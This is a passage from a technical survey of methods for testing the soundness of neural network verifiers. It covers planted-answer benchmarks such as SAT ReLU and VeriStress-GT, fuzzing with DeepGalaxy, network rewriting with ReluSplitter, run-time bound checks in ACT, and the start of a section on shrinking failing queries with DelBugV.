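To make a satisfiable formula, the generator chooses an assignment and then adds random clauses that the assignment satisfies. Like SoundnessBench, this method plants a counterexample, but it requires no training.

For an unsatisfiable formula, the generator starts from the contradiction "x₁ and not x₁". It then repeatedly picks a clause C and replaces it with the two clauses (C or x) and (C or not x), where x is a variable that C does not contain. The two new clauses are both true only if C is, so the formula stays unsatisfiable. Two such steps turn the contradiction into

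(x₁ or x₂), (x₁ or not x₂), (not x₁ or x₂), (not x₁ or not x₂).

Every assignment violates one of these four clauses, yet setting both inputs to 0.5 gives y₁ = 1. Checking one output alone is no longer enough to answer the query, because y₁ can reach 1 and y₂ can reach 0, but never at the same point. The C version has 48 satisfiable and 48 unsatisfiable formulas, with 5 to 144 variables and one to six clauses per variable.

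Undoing the generator's steps gives a short proof for every unsatisfiable formula. A verifier needs only one branch per clause, or 864 branches for the largest formulas, if it splits on the variables in the right order and its linear relaxation treats the two outputs together. A timeout on such a query therefore points to a poor search order or loose bounds. The short proofs also make these queries easier than unsatisfiable formulas in general, many of which have no known short proof.

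### What a small tolerance does

Solvers inside verifiers usually accept a constraint as satisfied if it holds within some tolerance. On SAT ReLU, the effect of this tolerance depends on its direction and on the kind of formula.

Every counterexample for a satisfiable formula lies exactly on the limit of both conditions, because y₁ never exceeds 1 and y₂ never falls below 0. If a verifier treats y₁ ≥ 1 as y₁ > 1, or requires a violation to exceed the limit by 0.000001, the altered query has no counterexample. The verifier then answers unsat, which is false for the query in the file. The answer is also wrong in floating-point arithmetic, which adds small whole numbers exactly. All the weights are whole numbers, so running the network at a satisfying assignment returns exactly 1 and 0.

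Slack in the other direction could in principle turn an unsatisfiable formula into a satisfiable query. If the verifier accepts y₁ ≥ 1 − τ and y₂ ≤ τ, the second condition puts the input within a total distance τ of some point with only 0s and 1s. Because the formula is unsatisfiable, that point violates a clause. The clause's literals are all 0 there, so at the input they add up to at most τ, and y₁ is therefore at most τ. The first condition then requires τ ≥ 1 − τ, so τ must be at least 0.5. If the verifier also lets each input leave its range by τ, a similar calculation gives a threshold of 1/(v + 2) for v inputs, or about 0.01 for 100 inputs.

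Tolerances in practice are far smaller than that, so a false sat on a SAT ReLU query comes from a different kind of error. A tester can also check a nearly valid counterexample by rounding each input to 0 or 1 and running the network again.

### Results on SAT ReLU

The study ran eight general-purpose program verifiers on the 96 SAT ReLU programs. CBMC gave 41 correct verdicts and 24 wrong ones, and all 24 reported violations that did not exist. ESBMC gave no wrong verdicts and 16 correct ones, solving all twelve formulas with 5 variables and four of those with 8. Pinaka solved one formula. PeSCo gave ten verdicts, all of them false proofs, and the other four tools decided nothing.

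PeSCo's ten errors are the false proofs mentioned in the first section, and they are the only false proofs in the main comparison of the eight tools. All ten came from the 48 programs that encode satisfiable formulas, out of 462 unsafe programs in the benchmark. A single fault may have caused all ten, so they are weak evidence about how many bugs SAT ReLU would find. They do show that a fault exposed by these formulas can go undetected on unrelated programs with known answers, including hundreds of unsafe ones.

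ESBMC's history also shows the value of known answers. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, written by ESBMC developers, ran past versions of the tool on the full set of 912 programs. The 2022 and 2023 versions gave many more safe verdicts than earlier ones, and a large portion of these were wrong. The cause was a faulty implementation of k-induction, a proof technique for programs with loops. The developers discovered the fault only after releasing the first version of their benchmark. The number of wrong verdicts then fell from 295 to 0, rose to 10 in the 2025 version and returned to 0 in 2026.

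Six of the seven ranked tools entered SAT ReLU at VNN-COMP 2025. One of them, SobolBox, samples inputs and improves the most extreme ones by local search, and its developer describes its unsat answers as "high-confidence but unsound". A known answer is especially useful for checking such a tool, because it exposes a false unsat even if no other entrant finds the satisfying assignment. The 2025 and 2026 scoring rules do not use the known answers and settle disagreements between tools by counterexample, so if all entrants answered unsat for a satisfiable formula, each would receive the ten points for a correct proof.

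### Networks built around a proof

SAT ReLU uses one kind of network, with one hidden layer. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) presents VeriStress-GT, a framework of nine constructions that cover fully connected, convolutional, attention and polynomial networks. Each construction has settings that make the query harder without changing its answer.

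One construction pairs neurons so that at least one of each pair is always active. Let x₀ be the centre of the region, w a vector of weights and γ a positive number. The two neurons of a pair receive

z₁ = w·(x − x₀) + γ and z₂ = −w·(x − x₀) + γ.

In each pair, z₁ and z₂ add up to 2γ for every x, so the larger is at least γ. The score for the correct class is the minimum, over all pairs, of max(ReLU(z₁), ReLU(z₂)), and all other scores are 0. The correct class therefore leads by at least γ for every input, inside or outside the region.

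With one pair, one input, w = 1, x₀ = 0, γ = 0.1 and the region [−1, 1], the score for the correct class is |x| + 0.1. Interval bounds allow both z₁ and z₂ to range from −0.9 to 1.1, so both ReLUs could be 0 at once. The lower bound on the margin is then 0, just too low to prove the property. Splitting the region at x = 0 fixes this, because z₂ is at least 0.1 on the left and z₁ is at least 0.1 on the right. The benchmark uses up to 128 such pairs on 100 inputs, so a verifier that resolves them by splitting can face an enormous number of combinations.

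The table shows how many queries each verifier proved for each of the nine constructions. A dash means the verifier does not support the network.

| Construction | Why there is no counterexample | Queries | α,β-CROWN | Marabou | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive pairs | one neuron of each pair receives at least γ | 14 | 13 | 2 | 6 | 14 | – |
| Exact radius | an optimiser finds the nearest counterexample, and the region stops short of it | 31 | 19 | 19 | 27 | 19 | 24 |
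| Input corners | the rival scores are convex, so they peak at a corner, and the generator computes every corner | 22 | 19 | 12 | 19 | 19 | – |
| Paired biases | ReLU(s + b) is at least ReLU(s + c) when b > c | 46 | 36 | 34 | 35 | 36 | 31 |
| Constant on the box | the first layers map the whole region to one point | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | – |
| Contracting convolutions | each block shrinks any perturbation | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
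| Softmax attention | the attention output can't move far enough to change the class | 17 | 17 | – | 17 | 17 | – |
| Linear attention | one position in the sequence keeps most of the weight | 18 | 18 | – | 18 | – | – |
| Polynomial network | a numerical search finds no decision boundary in the region | 22 | 16 | – | 11 | 0 | – |

Some labels are more certain than others. Seven of the constructions, with 172 of the 225 queries, come with a written proof about the network as a function on real numbers. The labels of the exact-radius queries depend on an optimiser, which solves a mixed-integer linear program (a problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers) for each rival class to find the smallest perturbation that makes the rival's score match the correct class's score. Such optimisers commonly stop once their solution is within about 0.01 percent of the best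 possible. Some of these queries use a region that extends to 99.99 percent of the computed distance, so their labels depend on how close the optimiser came to the true minimum.

The polynomial queries have the weakest labels. The generator searches each region from 50 random starts for a point where the margin is nearly 0, and keeps the query if it finds none. The paper says that all its queries have analytic proofs, but for these 22 the evidence is a failed search, as it is for SoundnessBench's regular instances. α,β-CROWN proved 16 of the 22, which makes those labels more credible, but relying on its results means trusting a verifier, which the design was meant to avoid.

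### The Difficulty Profile

A timeout doesn't show what made a query hard, so Troxell and colleagues describe each query with five numbers, called its Difficulty Profile. A tester can compute them without running a verifier. Their values for the one-pair example above are as follows.

| Quantity | How to compute it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum margin | smallest margin among sampled inputs | 0.1 |
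| Relative interval gap | (minimum margin − interval lower bound) ÷ size of the minimum margin | 1 |
| Unstable fraction | share of neurons whose interval includes both signs | 3 of 3 |
| Local complexity | logarithm of the number of distinct slopes among the samples, after rounding | log 2 ≈ 0.69 |
| Effective dimension | average of (sum of absolute slopes)² ÷ (sum of squared slopes) | 1 |

The third neuron in the example computes the maximum of the other two. The effective dimension is 1 if the margin depends on a single input, and r if it depends equally on r inputs. In practice, the formulas for the gap and the dimension have a small constant in the denominator to avoid division by 0.

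The constructions produce different combinations of these sources of difficulty. Exclusive pairs raise the interval gap, the unstable fraction and the effective dimension together, while the input-corner queries have loose intervals but almost no local complexity. Difficulty can also change sharply with one setting. In a series of polynomial networks, α,β-CROWN proved all five queries when the known boundary point lay 0.005 outside the region, but only one of five when it lay 0.0001 outside.

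The profile can also explain some failures on older benchmarks. In MNIST_fc, a set of 90 queries on digit classifiers, the last 16 have a relative interval gap of at least 200,000, far above the rest. This explanation rests on a correlation over a limited set of queries, and Troxell and colleagues do not claim that these five numbers are the only predictors of a verifier's running time. The profile describes how hard a query is to decide but does not indicate where a verifier is likely to be wrong.

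### False sat answers near the boundary

Troxell and colleagues ran five verifiers on the 225 robust queries with a limit of 600 seconds each.

| Verifier | Unsat (correct) | Sat (false) | Timeout or unknown | Error or unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 193 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 188 | 2 | 23 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 160 | 0 | 25 | 40 |
| Marabou | 122 | 5 | 41 | 57 |
| nnenum | 102 | 1 | 45 | 77 |

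(The results by construction add up to 105 proofs for nnenum instead of 102. The other four totals agree.)

Eight of the 773 definite answers (about 1 percent) were false, and Marabou gave five of the eight. Troxell and colleagues attribute many of the errors mainly to numerical tolerance. Several verifiers wrongly answered sat when the region extended to 99.9 percent of the exact distance to the nearest counterexample.

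For example, suppose a network has a single input x, the margin is 0.05 − x, and the region is centred at 0. The nearest counterexample is then at x = 0.05. A region that extends to 99.9 percent of that distance ends at 0.04995, where the margin is still positive, at 0.00005. The property holds, but a verifier with a tolerance of 0.0001 treats this point as a counterexample. Under the VNN-COMP 2026 rules, as Ladner and colleagues describe them, reporting it would earn full points but could not count against another tool's proof.

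Whether this is a bug depends on what the verifier guarantees. A tool that documents its tolerance has correctly answered a slightly different question, but a user who takes sat to mean that a real counterexample exists has still received a false answer. As the first section explained, running the network doesn't always show whether a counterexample is real when the margin is this small, so the error has to be identified from the known label.

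These results cannot reveal false unsat answers, because all 225 queries are robust and unsat is always correct. A program that always answered unsat would get a perfect score. SAT ReLU avoids this weakness by including both sat and unsat queries. VeriStress-GT tested soundness on a separate set of queries.

### A bug in the handling of "or"

The exact-radius construction can also produce queries with a known counterexample, if the region extends slightly beyond the computed distance. When Troxell and colleagues tried such queries, one popular open-source verifier returned unsat. They withheld its name to keep their paper anonymous during peer review.

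The cause was a fault in how the verifier combined partial results. For a multi-class classifier, a counterexample is an input on which any incorrect class scores higher than the correct one. A verifier may check the incorrect classes one at a time. It should return sat if any of them can score higher than the correct class, and unsat only if it has ruled out all of them. In this tool, an optional mixed-integer programming step before the main search appeared to return the result for the last class it had checked. If an earlier class could score higher than the correct one but the last could not, the step reported unsat.

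The size of the region determines whether the error appears. In a large region, every rival class can probably overtake the correct one, so the last check succeeds and the faulty code gives the right answer. Just beyond the exact distance, usually only the nearest rival can. With five classes, as in the exact-radius queries, the nearest of the four rivals comes last in a random order only a quarter of the time, so the bug would produce a false unsat on about three quarters of such queries.

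Neither of the other benchmarks could have revealed the fault, because it needs at least two alternatives. The original SoundnessBench networks have two labels, so there is only one rival label, and a SAT ReLU counterexample is a single pair of conditions joined by "and".

Troxell and colleagues proposed a correction that keeps the status of every alternative. It returns sat as soon as one is possible, unsat only after ruling out all of them, and unknown otherwise. The developers quickly reviewed and approved it.

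### Networks that nobody would train

One objection to both designs is that their networks look nothing like trained ones. SAT ReLU has only whole-number weights, and in several of the VeriStress-GT constructions the scores of all rival classes are always 0. Verifiers simplify networks before they start and choose where to split by estimating the effect of each split, so an artificial network may cause them to run different code than a trained one would. The results partly support this objection, because 186 of the 1,125 runs ended because of an error or an unsupported network. None of the nine constructions contains a pooling layer, so they would also have missed the average-pooling bug in auto_LiRPA.

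Troxell and colleagues address this objection only indirectly, through parts of their design. Two of their constructions can include an arbitrary network. In the constant-on-the-box construction, the network follows layers that reduce the whole region to one point. It can be as large and realistic as the tester likes, but the verifier only has to evaluate it at that point, and four of the five verifiers finished these queries in about 4 to 6 seconds on average. The paired-bias construction is more demanding because the arbitrary convolutional layers come first and process the full region. However, the property holds whatever values those layers produce, so a verifier with a bug that made its bounds on them too tight would still correctly return unsat.

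The paper also computes Difficulty Profiles for two benchmarks of trained networks, and the comparison partly supports the objection. The constructed queries cover many kinds of difficulty but not the extremes that trained networks reach. The interval gaps of the hardest MNIST_fc queries are several orders of magnitude larger than any in VeriStress-GT. In oval21, a set of trained image classifiers, some queries have an effective dimension above 1,000, while most of the fully connected VeriStress-GT networks have 50 or 100 inputs, so their effective dimension can't exceed those numbers.

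The objection applies much less to a bug that a constructed query has already exposed. The faulty "or" affects any robustness query with several rival classes if the optional step is switched on, and such queries are routine for trained classifiers. An artificial network was enough to reveal the bug because the faulty code doesn't depend on where the weights came from.

The exact-radius construction avoids most of the problem, because it works on any ReLU network that the optimiser can solve exactly, including a trained one. A region that extends slightly beyond the nearest counterexample gives a query with a known sat answer. The few inputs that violate the property lie close to the region's edge, where an attack may well miss them even without special training to hide them. The need for an exact solution limits the size of the network. The networks in the published set have 50 inputs and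 two hidden layers of at most 100 neurons each.

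## Mutating queries and comparing answers: DeepGalaxy, ReluSplitter and run-time bound checks

Queries with known answers can be built in only a few ways, which limits the networks that a tester can try. Fuzzing avoids this limit by running a program on many generated or mutated inputs, but the tester then needs another way to recognise a wrong answer. Fuzzing was used on older tools that also issue proofs before it was used on neural network verifiers. *DeepGalaxy* (Xie and Zhang, 2022) names two forerunners. YinYang tests SMT solvers such as Z3 and CVC4, which decide whether logical formulas involving arithmetic have a solution. It fuses two formulas that are either both satisfiable or both unsatisfiable. The fused formula has the same status, so a solver that answers otherwise is wrong. MCFuzz tests software model checkers, which try to prove properties of ordinary programs, by asking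 whether a program can reach a given branch. If a run reaches a branch that the checker calls unreachable, the checker is wrong.

### How DeepGalaxy works

DeepGalaxy applies fuzzing to neural network verifiers, which Xie and Zhang believe nobody had done automatically before. It starts with a pool of one seed query. In each round it picks a query from the pool, applies a randomly chosen mutation and gives the result to every verifier. If two answers differ, DeepGalaxy reports a bug. Otherwise it adds the mutated query to the pool, where later rounds can mutate it again. DeepGalaxy also counts a verifier crash as a bug.

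The seed network classifies handwritten digits and has three hidden layers of 50 neurons each. The seed property requires the network to give the same answer for every image within a distance of 0.1 from a fixed image. A mutation can alter either the network or the property.

| Mutation | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Gaussian fuzzing | adds random noise (mean 0, standard deviation 0.5) to weights |
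| Weight shuffling | rearranges the incoming weights of one neuron |
| Neuron effect blocking | sets a neuron's outgoing weights to 0 |
| Neuron activation inverse | flips the sign of a value before the activation function |
| Neuron switch | exchanges the effects of two neurons on the next layer |
| Constant addition or subtraction | adds a random value to a constant in the property, or subtracts one |
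| Constant removal | deletes a constant from the property |
| Constant switch | exchanges two constants in the property |

DeepGalaxy can pick a query from the pool at random, always take the newest, or choose randomly between these two rules each time. Taking the newest query builds long chains of mutations that move far from the seed, while random picks keep returning to earlier queries. Xie and Zhang report no comparison of the three strategies, or of the mutations, so their experiment doesn't show which parts of the design matter.

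### Five bugs of unknown kind

Xie and Zhang tested three verifiers that use quite different methods. Marabou extends SMT solving techniques, ERAN computes an outer approximation of the values each layer can take, and Neurify refines interval bounds with linear relaxations. DeepGalaxy found two bugs in Marabou, two in ERAN and one in Neurify. ERAN's developers confirmed both ERAN bugs and fixed one. The Marabou and Neurify developers had not confirmed the other three when the paper appeared.

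The five bugs may not all be wrong answers, because crashes count too. Xie and Zhang don't say how many were crashes and how many were disagreements, or whether any verifier gave a false unsat, so the number of confirmed soundness bugs could be anything from zero to two. A round took 39.6 seconds on average on an ordinary computer, which allows about 2,200 rounds a day, but the paper doesn't say how many rounds it took to find the five bugs.

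The rule for comparing answers also needs care. ERAN is incomplete, so it can fail to prove a true property that Marabou proves. The published algorithm reports a bug whenever two results differ, so if it treats "unknown" as a result, it would report a bug here although neither tool has made a mistake. Elsewhere the paper blames a verifier whose answer differs from all the others. Under that rule, if two verifiers wrongly answered unsat and a third correctly answered sat, the third would be blamed. A valid counterexample is better evidence than any majority. Xie and Zhang did inspect the reports by hand before sending them to developers.

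Large random mutations also tend to make queries easy. Each neuron in the first hidden layer has 784 incoming weights, one per pixel. If Gaussian fuzzing changed all of them, the noise in each weight would have an average size of about 0.4. Changing every pixel by 0.1 in the worst direction could then move the neuron's input by about 31 (0.1 × 784 × 0.4), while on a typical digit the noise adds only about 5 to that input. Such a network almost certainly violates the robustness property, and an attack would find a counterexample at once. A query with such an easy counterexample would do little to test a verifier's proof code. The paper doesn't state how many weights a mutation changes, so this calculation assumes an extreme case.

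Xie and Zhang planned a larger experiment with more types of verifier and a third kind of mutation that would change the verifier's configuration. Configuration matters because some bugs, such as the faulty "or" that Troxell and colleagues found, appear only with an optional step switched on. Later work has mostly used other methods. Elsaleh and Katz automatically shrank queries that verifiers had already answered wrongly in competition, and others constructed queries with known answers. The verifier ACT, which entered VNN-COMP in 2026, includes a fuzzer, but it mutates a network's inputs to search for violations and so tests the network rather than the verifier.

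### Mutations with a predictable effect

Some of DeepGalaxy's mutations could serve as metamorphic tests, which need only one verifier. For example, a neuron switch exchanges the outgoing connections of two neurons. If a tester also exchanged their incoming weights and biases, the two neurons would trade places and the network would compute the same function, so the correct answer would stay the same.

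Enlarging the region can also turn unsat into sat, but never sat into unsat. A verifier that reports a counterexample at a distance of 0.1 and then proves the same property at 0.15 has given contradictory answers. DeepGalaxy performs this mutation, from 0.1 to 0.15 in the paper's example, but uses it only to compare tools.

ReluSplitter, by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University, rewrites a network to destabilise neurons, which makes verification harder but leaves the network's function unchanged. A ReLU neuron is stable if its input keeps the same sign throughout the region, so that the neuron either always passes its input on unchanged or always outputs 0. A verifier can treat a stable neuron exactly, but it has to approximate an unstable one or split it into cases.

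A small invented example shows how such a rewriting can work. Let x range over [−1, 1] and let the property be h > 0, where

h(x) = ReLU(x + 2) − ReLU(x + 3) + 1.2.

The first neuron's input lies between 1 and 3 and the second's between 2 and 4, so both are stable. A verifier with linear bounds replaces each neuron's output with its input, gets h = 0.2 for every x and returns unsat without splitting.

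Now rewrite the first neuron. Since ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x,

ReLU(x + 2) = ReLU(2 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x))

for every x, inside or outside the region. The two new neurons receive x and −x, and both are unstable. The usual linear upper bound for ReLU(−x) on this region is (1 − x)/2, which is 0.5 at x = 0, while the lower bound for ReLU(x) there is 0. The verifier's lower bound on h at x = 0 is then

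2 + 0 − 0.5 − 3 + 1.2 = −0.3,

so it can no longer prove the property in one step. It has to split the region at 0, after which the bounds are exact again and give h = 0.2 on both sides. A network with many rewritten neurons may require a very large number of splits.

The rewritten network computes the same function as the original, so if a verifier answers sat for one and unsat for the other, at least one answer is wrong. The tester can then run the reported counterexample on both networks. If it is valid, the unsat answer is wrong. A timeout on the harder version does not contradict an answer on the other. Rounding is the one complication, because the extra additions and subtractions can make a borderline counterexample valid in only one version.

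### What ReluSplitter has tested in the competition

ReluSplitter became a VNN-COMP benchmark, which Kaulen and colleagues describe in the 2025 report. The benchmark takes its seed queries from four older ones (ACAS Xu, MNIST_FC, Oval21 and Cifar Biasfield) and includes both the seeds and their rewritten versions. A rewritten query keeps the original property and gets three times the seed's time limit.

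The 2026 edition had 120 queries. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each answered all of them, 96 as unsat and 24 as sat. Only an early version of a verifier called Agate received penalties, 18 in total. Its developer reports that a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples made them invalid. This probably explains all 18 penalties, because Agate received no credit for any sat answer in the whole competition.

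No other tool seems to have contradicted itself. Seven tools each received credit for 24 counterexamples, so several tools could expose a false unsat on any query with a counterexample. A tool that answered sat for a seed and unsat for its rewritten version, or the reverse, should therefore have received a penalty. A contradiction could have escaped a penalty only if the counterexample was borderline, because the organisers accept some of these without using them against other tools.

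However, this clean result provides little evidence about false proofs. SuperSimple, which looks for counterexamples only with PGD, found all 24. The rewriting preserves the network's function and therefore the gradient that an attack follows, so PGD finds a counterexample as easily in the rewritten network as in the seed, before any proof code runs.

The benchmark also has fewer separate tests than its 120 queries suggest. It has 20 property files and 104 networks, which would fit 20 seed queries on four original networks, with five rewritten versions of each seed query. The 24 queries with counterexamples would then come from just four seeds, so a tester looking for false unsat answers would have only four separate cases.

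A tester could make ReluSplitter more useful by switching off the verifiers' attacks. Each sat seed would then go to the proof procedure, and its rewritten versions would make the procedure use different splits and bounds. The tester could also start from seeds with counterexamples that attacks miss, such as those of Zhou and colleagues, although many verifiers already run out of time on these.

The 96 unsat queries are more useful for measuring how much harder the rewriting makes a proof. ACT proved 90 of them, NeuralSAT 84, PyRAT 70, Bright 58, NNV 51 and SuperSimple 28. A tool that can prove a seed but not its rewritten version has shown a weakness in its search, but not a soundness bug.

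### Checking bounds against real runs

Comparing tools' answers and rewriting queries reveal a bug only if some final answer is wrong. ACT, developed by Guanqin Zhang and Yulei Sui at the University of New South Wales, includes a check that can catch a bug before it causes a wrong answer. As Ladner and colleagues describe it, ACT runs the network on sampled inputs and compares the resulting values with the bounds it has computed. Bounds are supposed to contain every possible value, so a single value outside them proves that they are wrong. ACT's developers credit the method to a 2026 paper by Kaijie Liu and Yulei Sui, who call it concrete-abstract consistency.

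The small network from the first section shows the advantage. It computes f(x) = 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) on [−2, 1]. Code that forgets to swap the two ends of an interval gives ReLU(−x) an upper limit of 0, but ReLU(−x) is 1 at x = −1. Every negative x reveals the error, and two thirds of the region is negative. Only a sixth of the region, from −2 to −1.5, consists of counterexamples that would refute the final answer.

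The check can also catch a mistake when the final answer is right. If the constant 1.5 in the network were 2.5, f would be at least 0.5 everywhere and the property would hold. The faulty code and every correct verifier would answer unsat, so comparing answers could not reveal the mistake. The value 1 at x = −1 would still lie outside the bounds, and the developer could tell from this which layer to examine.

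Random samples become much less effective as the number of inputs grows. Suppose a neuron adds up 75 inputs, each between −1 and 1. Its true upper limit is 75, but for random inputs the sum has a standard deviation of only 5. If a bug set the upper limit to 30, only a sum more than six standard deviations above the mean would expose it, and the chance of finding one in a million random samples is less than one in a thousand. Setting every input to 1 exposes the bug immediately. For neurons in the first layer, the signs of the weights show which corner of the region to try. For later layers, a tester could use an attack that pushes one neuron's value up or down instead of looking for a counterexample.

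Branch and bound adds a second problem, because each subproblem's bounds apply only to inputs in its part of the region. After 20 splits that each halve the region, a random sample falls into a given subproblem about once in a million tries. It is easier to take a sample first and then look up the subproblem that contains it. This would also check for lost branches, since a sample that belongs to no subproblem shows that part of the region is missing. Only comparing values with bounds would not detect the gap, because the bounds of the remaining subproblems could all be correct.

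The sampled runs must also be independent of the code under test. If a verifier loads a layer incorrectly and then uses the same incorrect network for both the bounds and the runs, the check will miss the error. Running the original file in a separate program such as ONNX Runtime avoids this. Small rounding differences would then put some values just outside correct bounds, so the tester needs to allow a tolerance.

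### Proving the rules instead of sampling

Sampling can reveal a wrong bound but can't prove that a bound is right. *ConstraintFlow* (2024) introduces a language for writing the rules that a verifier uses to compute bounds, and an automatic procedure that tries to prove each rule. To test the procedure, its developers inserted random errors into the rules of existing verifiers. They replaced plus with minus and maximum with minimum, or used an upper limit where the rule needed a lower one, much like the forgotten swap above. The procedure detected the errors for every type of operation, usually in less than a second for the basic ones.

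*Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025) explains how such a proof can cover many networks without listing each one. Its tool, ProveSound, replaces the concrete network with a symbolic one that represents every network up to a chosen size, then passes the resulting formula to an SMT solver. In *ConstraintFlow*'s experiments, the size limit was 2,048 neurons in the previous layer for affine operations (weighted sums) but only 10 for max pooling.

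Unlike these proofs, which cover the rules as written, ACT checks the numbers that a program produces. A proof of the rule for bounding an average would not have revealed the auto_LiRPA fault, because the rule was correct but the library applied it to the wrong groups of values. In the worked example, the library's upper bound was 1, but the true value at the centre of the region was 1.5. One sampled run at the centre would have revealed the fault, even though the network behaves correctly there and the run is not a counterexample.

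### A proof record that comparison cannot settle

One of ACT's own 2026 results calls for such a check. The competition's vision transformer benchmark has 200 queries on two networks. ACT answered unsat on all 200 and received full points. The next best tool, α,β-CROWN, proved 123, followed by Vibecheck with 111 and PyRAT with 70. But on CIFAR100, a set of large image classifiers, ACT proved 35 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 127.

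ACT may handle transformers better than its competitors, or its bounds for some part of these networks may be too tight. The answers don't distinguish these explanations, because no tool found a counterexample on any of the 200 queries, and a program that always answered unsat would have received the same 2,000 points. The benchmark's developers had removed every query on which PGD found a counterexample with 1,000 restarts, and they caution that the remaining set may not reveal soundness problems.

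A bound check could help test the 200 proofs without a counterexample. Anyone with access to ACT's intermediate bounds could run the two transformers on many inputs from each region, push individual neurons towards their limits, and look for a value outside the bounds. A violation would prove a fault, and finding none after a thorough search would make the proofs more credible. The competition report doesn't say whether ACT's built-in check was active on these queries.

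ACT also received ten penalties on other benchmarks, seven of them on a set of 72 queries about shifted digit images. On that set it received credit for all 64 properties that hold and for one of the eight counterexamples, so the penalties must concern the other seven queries. They could be for false proofs or invalid counterexamples. If they are for false proofs, the check either was not running or missed the cause.

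### When verifiers share code

Differential testing works best when the tools fail independently, but Ladner and colleagues report that many of the 2026 entrants share components or developers. NeuralSAT, for example, uses auto_LiRPA, according to Zhou and colleagues.

| What they share | Tools |
|---|---|
| auto_LiRPA (bounds) | α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, SuperSimple |
| Gurobi (optimisation) | α,β-CROWN on some benchmarks, NeuralSAT, Bright, Vibecheck; optional in ACT and nnenum |
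| Developers at Stony Brook | nnenum, Vibecheck |
| Developers at Vanderbilt | NNV and its successor n2v |

The problem predates the competition. *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation* (2019) points out that two early verifiers, Reluplex and Planet, relied on the linear programming solver GLPK, whose floating-point arithmetic doesn't guarantee sound results. If rounding made GLPK report a solvable problem as unsolvable, either verifier could discard a branch that contained a counterexample. Both would be wrong if they sent GLPK the same problem, but they would often split a query into different problems. Comparing their answers is therefore more likely to reveal an error in a shared solver than one in a shared bound function, which both tools apply to the same layers.

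Separate code doesn't guarantee independent mistakes either. Bright's developers wrote their own program, but it implements published bounding techniques that α,β-CROWN also uses, so an error in a published formula could appear in both verifiers.

Adding an independent tool to a comparison helps only if that tool finds a valid counterexample. The average-pooling fault made α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT agree on false proofs. PyRAT has its own code, but it would not have contradicted them because it decided none of the planted queries that it ran.

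Tools that share a library can also give different answers, because each adds its own code. On SAT ReLU, α,β-CROWN answered all 100 queries correctly, while SuperSimple received 14 penalties. SuperSimple's 31 accepted proofs on the same benchmark are suspicious too, because it doesn't branch, and sound linear bounds on single neurons can't prove the property without branching. According to the benchmark's description, its formulas are 3-SAT (three literals per clause), so the first output can reach 1 even for an unsatisfiable formula, and such bounds can't rule out a second output of 0.

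Confusing "at most 1" with "less than 1" would explain both numbers. A program with this fault would take an upper bound of 1 on the first output as a proof of safety, although counterexamples lie exactly at this bound. Its proofs would be correct only for unsatisfiable formulas. This explanation is a conjecture based only on the totals. If it is correct, ACT's check would not detect the fault, because every value in every run lies within the computed bounds.

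### Which bugs each test can reveal

The table applies the three tests to faults from this and earlier sections. Its entries assume that the query has a counterexample, except those for the bound check, which doesn't need one.

| Fault | Comparing two verifiers | Rewriting the network | Checking bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong bound formula in one tool | yes, if the other answers sat | only if the new bounds change the answer | yes, if a run leaves the bounds |
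| Wrong pooling groups in a shared library | no, if both tools answer unsat | unlikely, since the pooling layer stays the same | yes |
| Lost branch | yes, if the other answers sat | possible, since the splits change | only if it also looks for samples without a subproblem |
| Faulty "or" over rival classes | yes, if the other answers sat | unlikely, since the classes and their order stay the same | no |
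| Misread property file | yes, unless both misread it | no, since the file stays the same | no |
| "At most" confused with "less than" | yes, if the other answers sat | unlikely | no |

Comparing answers covers the most kinds of fault, but each "yes" in its column depends on a second tool finding a counterexample. The run-time bound check does not need a second tool, and it covers the code in which developers repeat similar work for every type of layer. It does not check the steps that turn bounds into an answer.

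Anyone who can run a verifier can compare its answers or give it a rewritten query, but a bound check also requires access to its intermediate results. PyRAT's source code is closed, for example, so an outside tester would have to rely on its developers to export the bounds.

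## DelBugV: shrinking a query that makes a verifier fail

A developer who learns that a verifier gave a wrong answer still has to find the faulty code, and the query itself is of little help. An ACAS Xu network, small by current standards, has 300 hidden neurons, and a verifier may split the query many times before it answers. The mistake could be in any of thousands of calculations, and nobody can tell whether an intermediate bound such as 3.7182 is right just by looking at it. The bugs in the earlier worked examples were easy to see because the networks had only a few neurons.

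Delta debugging automatically shrinks a large failing input by removing parts of it while the failure persists. Elsaleh and Katz built DelBugV to do this for neural network verifiers, and they know of no earlier tool that did.

### From web pages to networks

*Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* (Zeller and Hildebrandt, 2002) describes the basic algorithm, ddmin. It treats the failing input as a list of parts, such as lines or characters, and tests each half of the list separately. If one half still causes the failure, ddmin continues with that half. If neither does, it cuts the list into smaller pieces, tests each piece alone and the list with each piece removed, and continues with whatever still fails. It stops when the failure disappears no matter which single part is removed. A smaller failing input may still exist, but finding the smallest one could require testing every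 subset of the list. In one case, printing an 896-line web page crashed the Mozilla browser, and ddmin reduced the page to a single eight-character tag after 57 tests.

Developers of SMT solvers already rely on this technique. *ddSMT 2.0* (Kremer, Niemetz and Preiner, 2021) notes that these solvers are so complex that analysing large failing inputs by hand is usually infeasible.

A network is harder to shrink than a web page because deleting a layer usually changes every output, which may remove the counterexample and therefore the failure. DelBugV instead replaces parts of the network with simpler ones that give the same result at one chosen input.

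### The loop

DelBugV needs a query on which one verifier answers sat and another answers unsat. Running the network on the claimed counterexample shows which of the two is faulty, and the other becomes the oracle, although an invalid counterexample doesn't prove that the oracle's unsat is right. DelBugV then repeats these steps:

1. List the possible simplifications of the current network in order of preference.
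2. Apply the next one on the list and give the smaller query to both verifiers.
3. Keep the smaller network if the faulty verifier reports an invalid counterexample, or if one verifier answers sat and the other unsat. Then return to step 1.
4. Otherwise, undo the change and return to step 2. This includes cases where either verifier times out or stops with an error.

The process ends when every simplification on the list has failed or the time runs out. As in ddmin, no single available step can shrink the resulting network further, but a smaller failing network may exist.

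### Three ways to simplify a network

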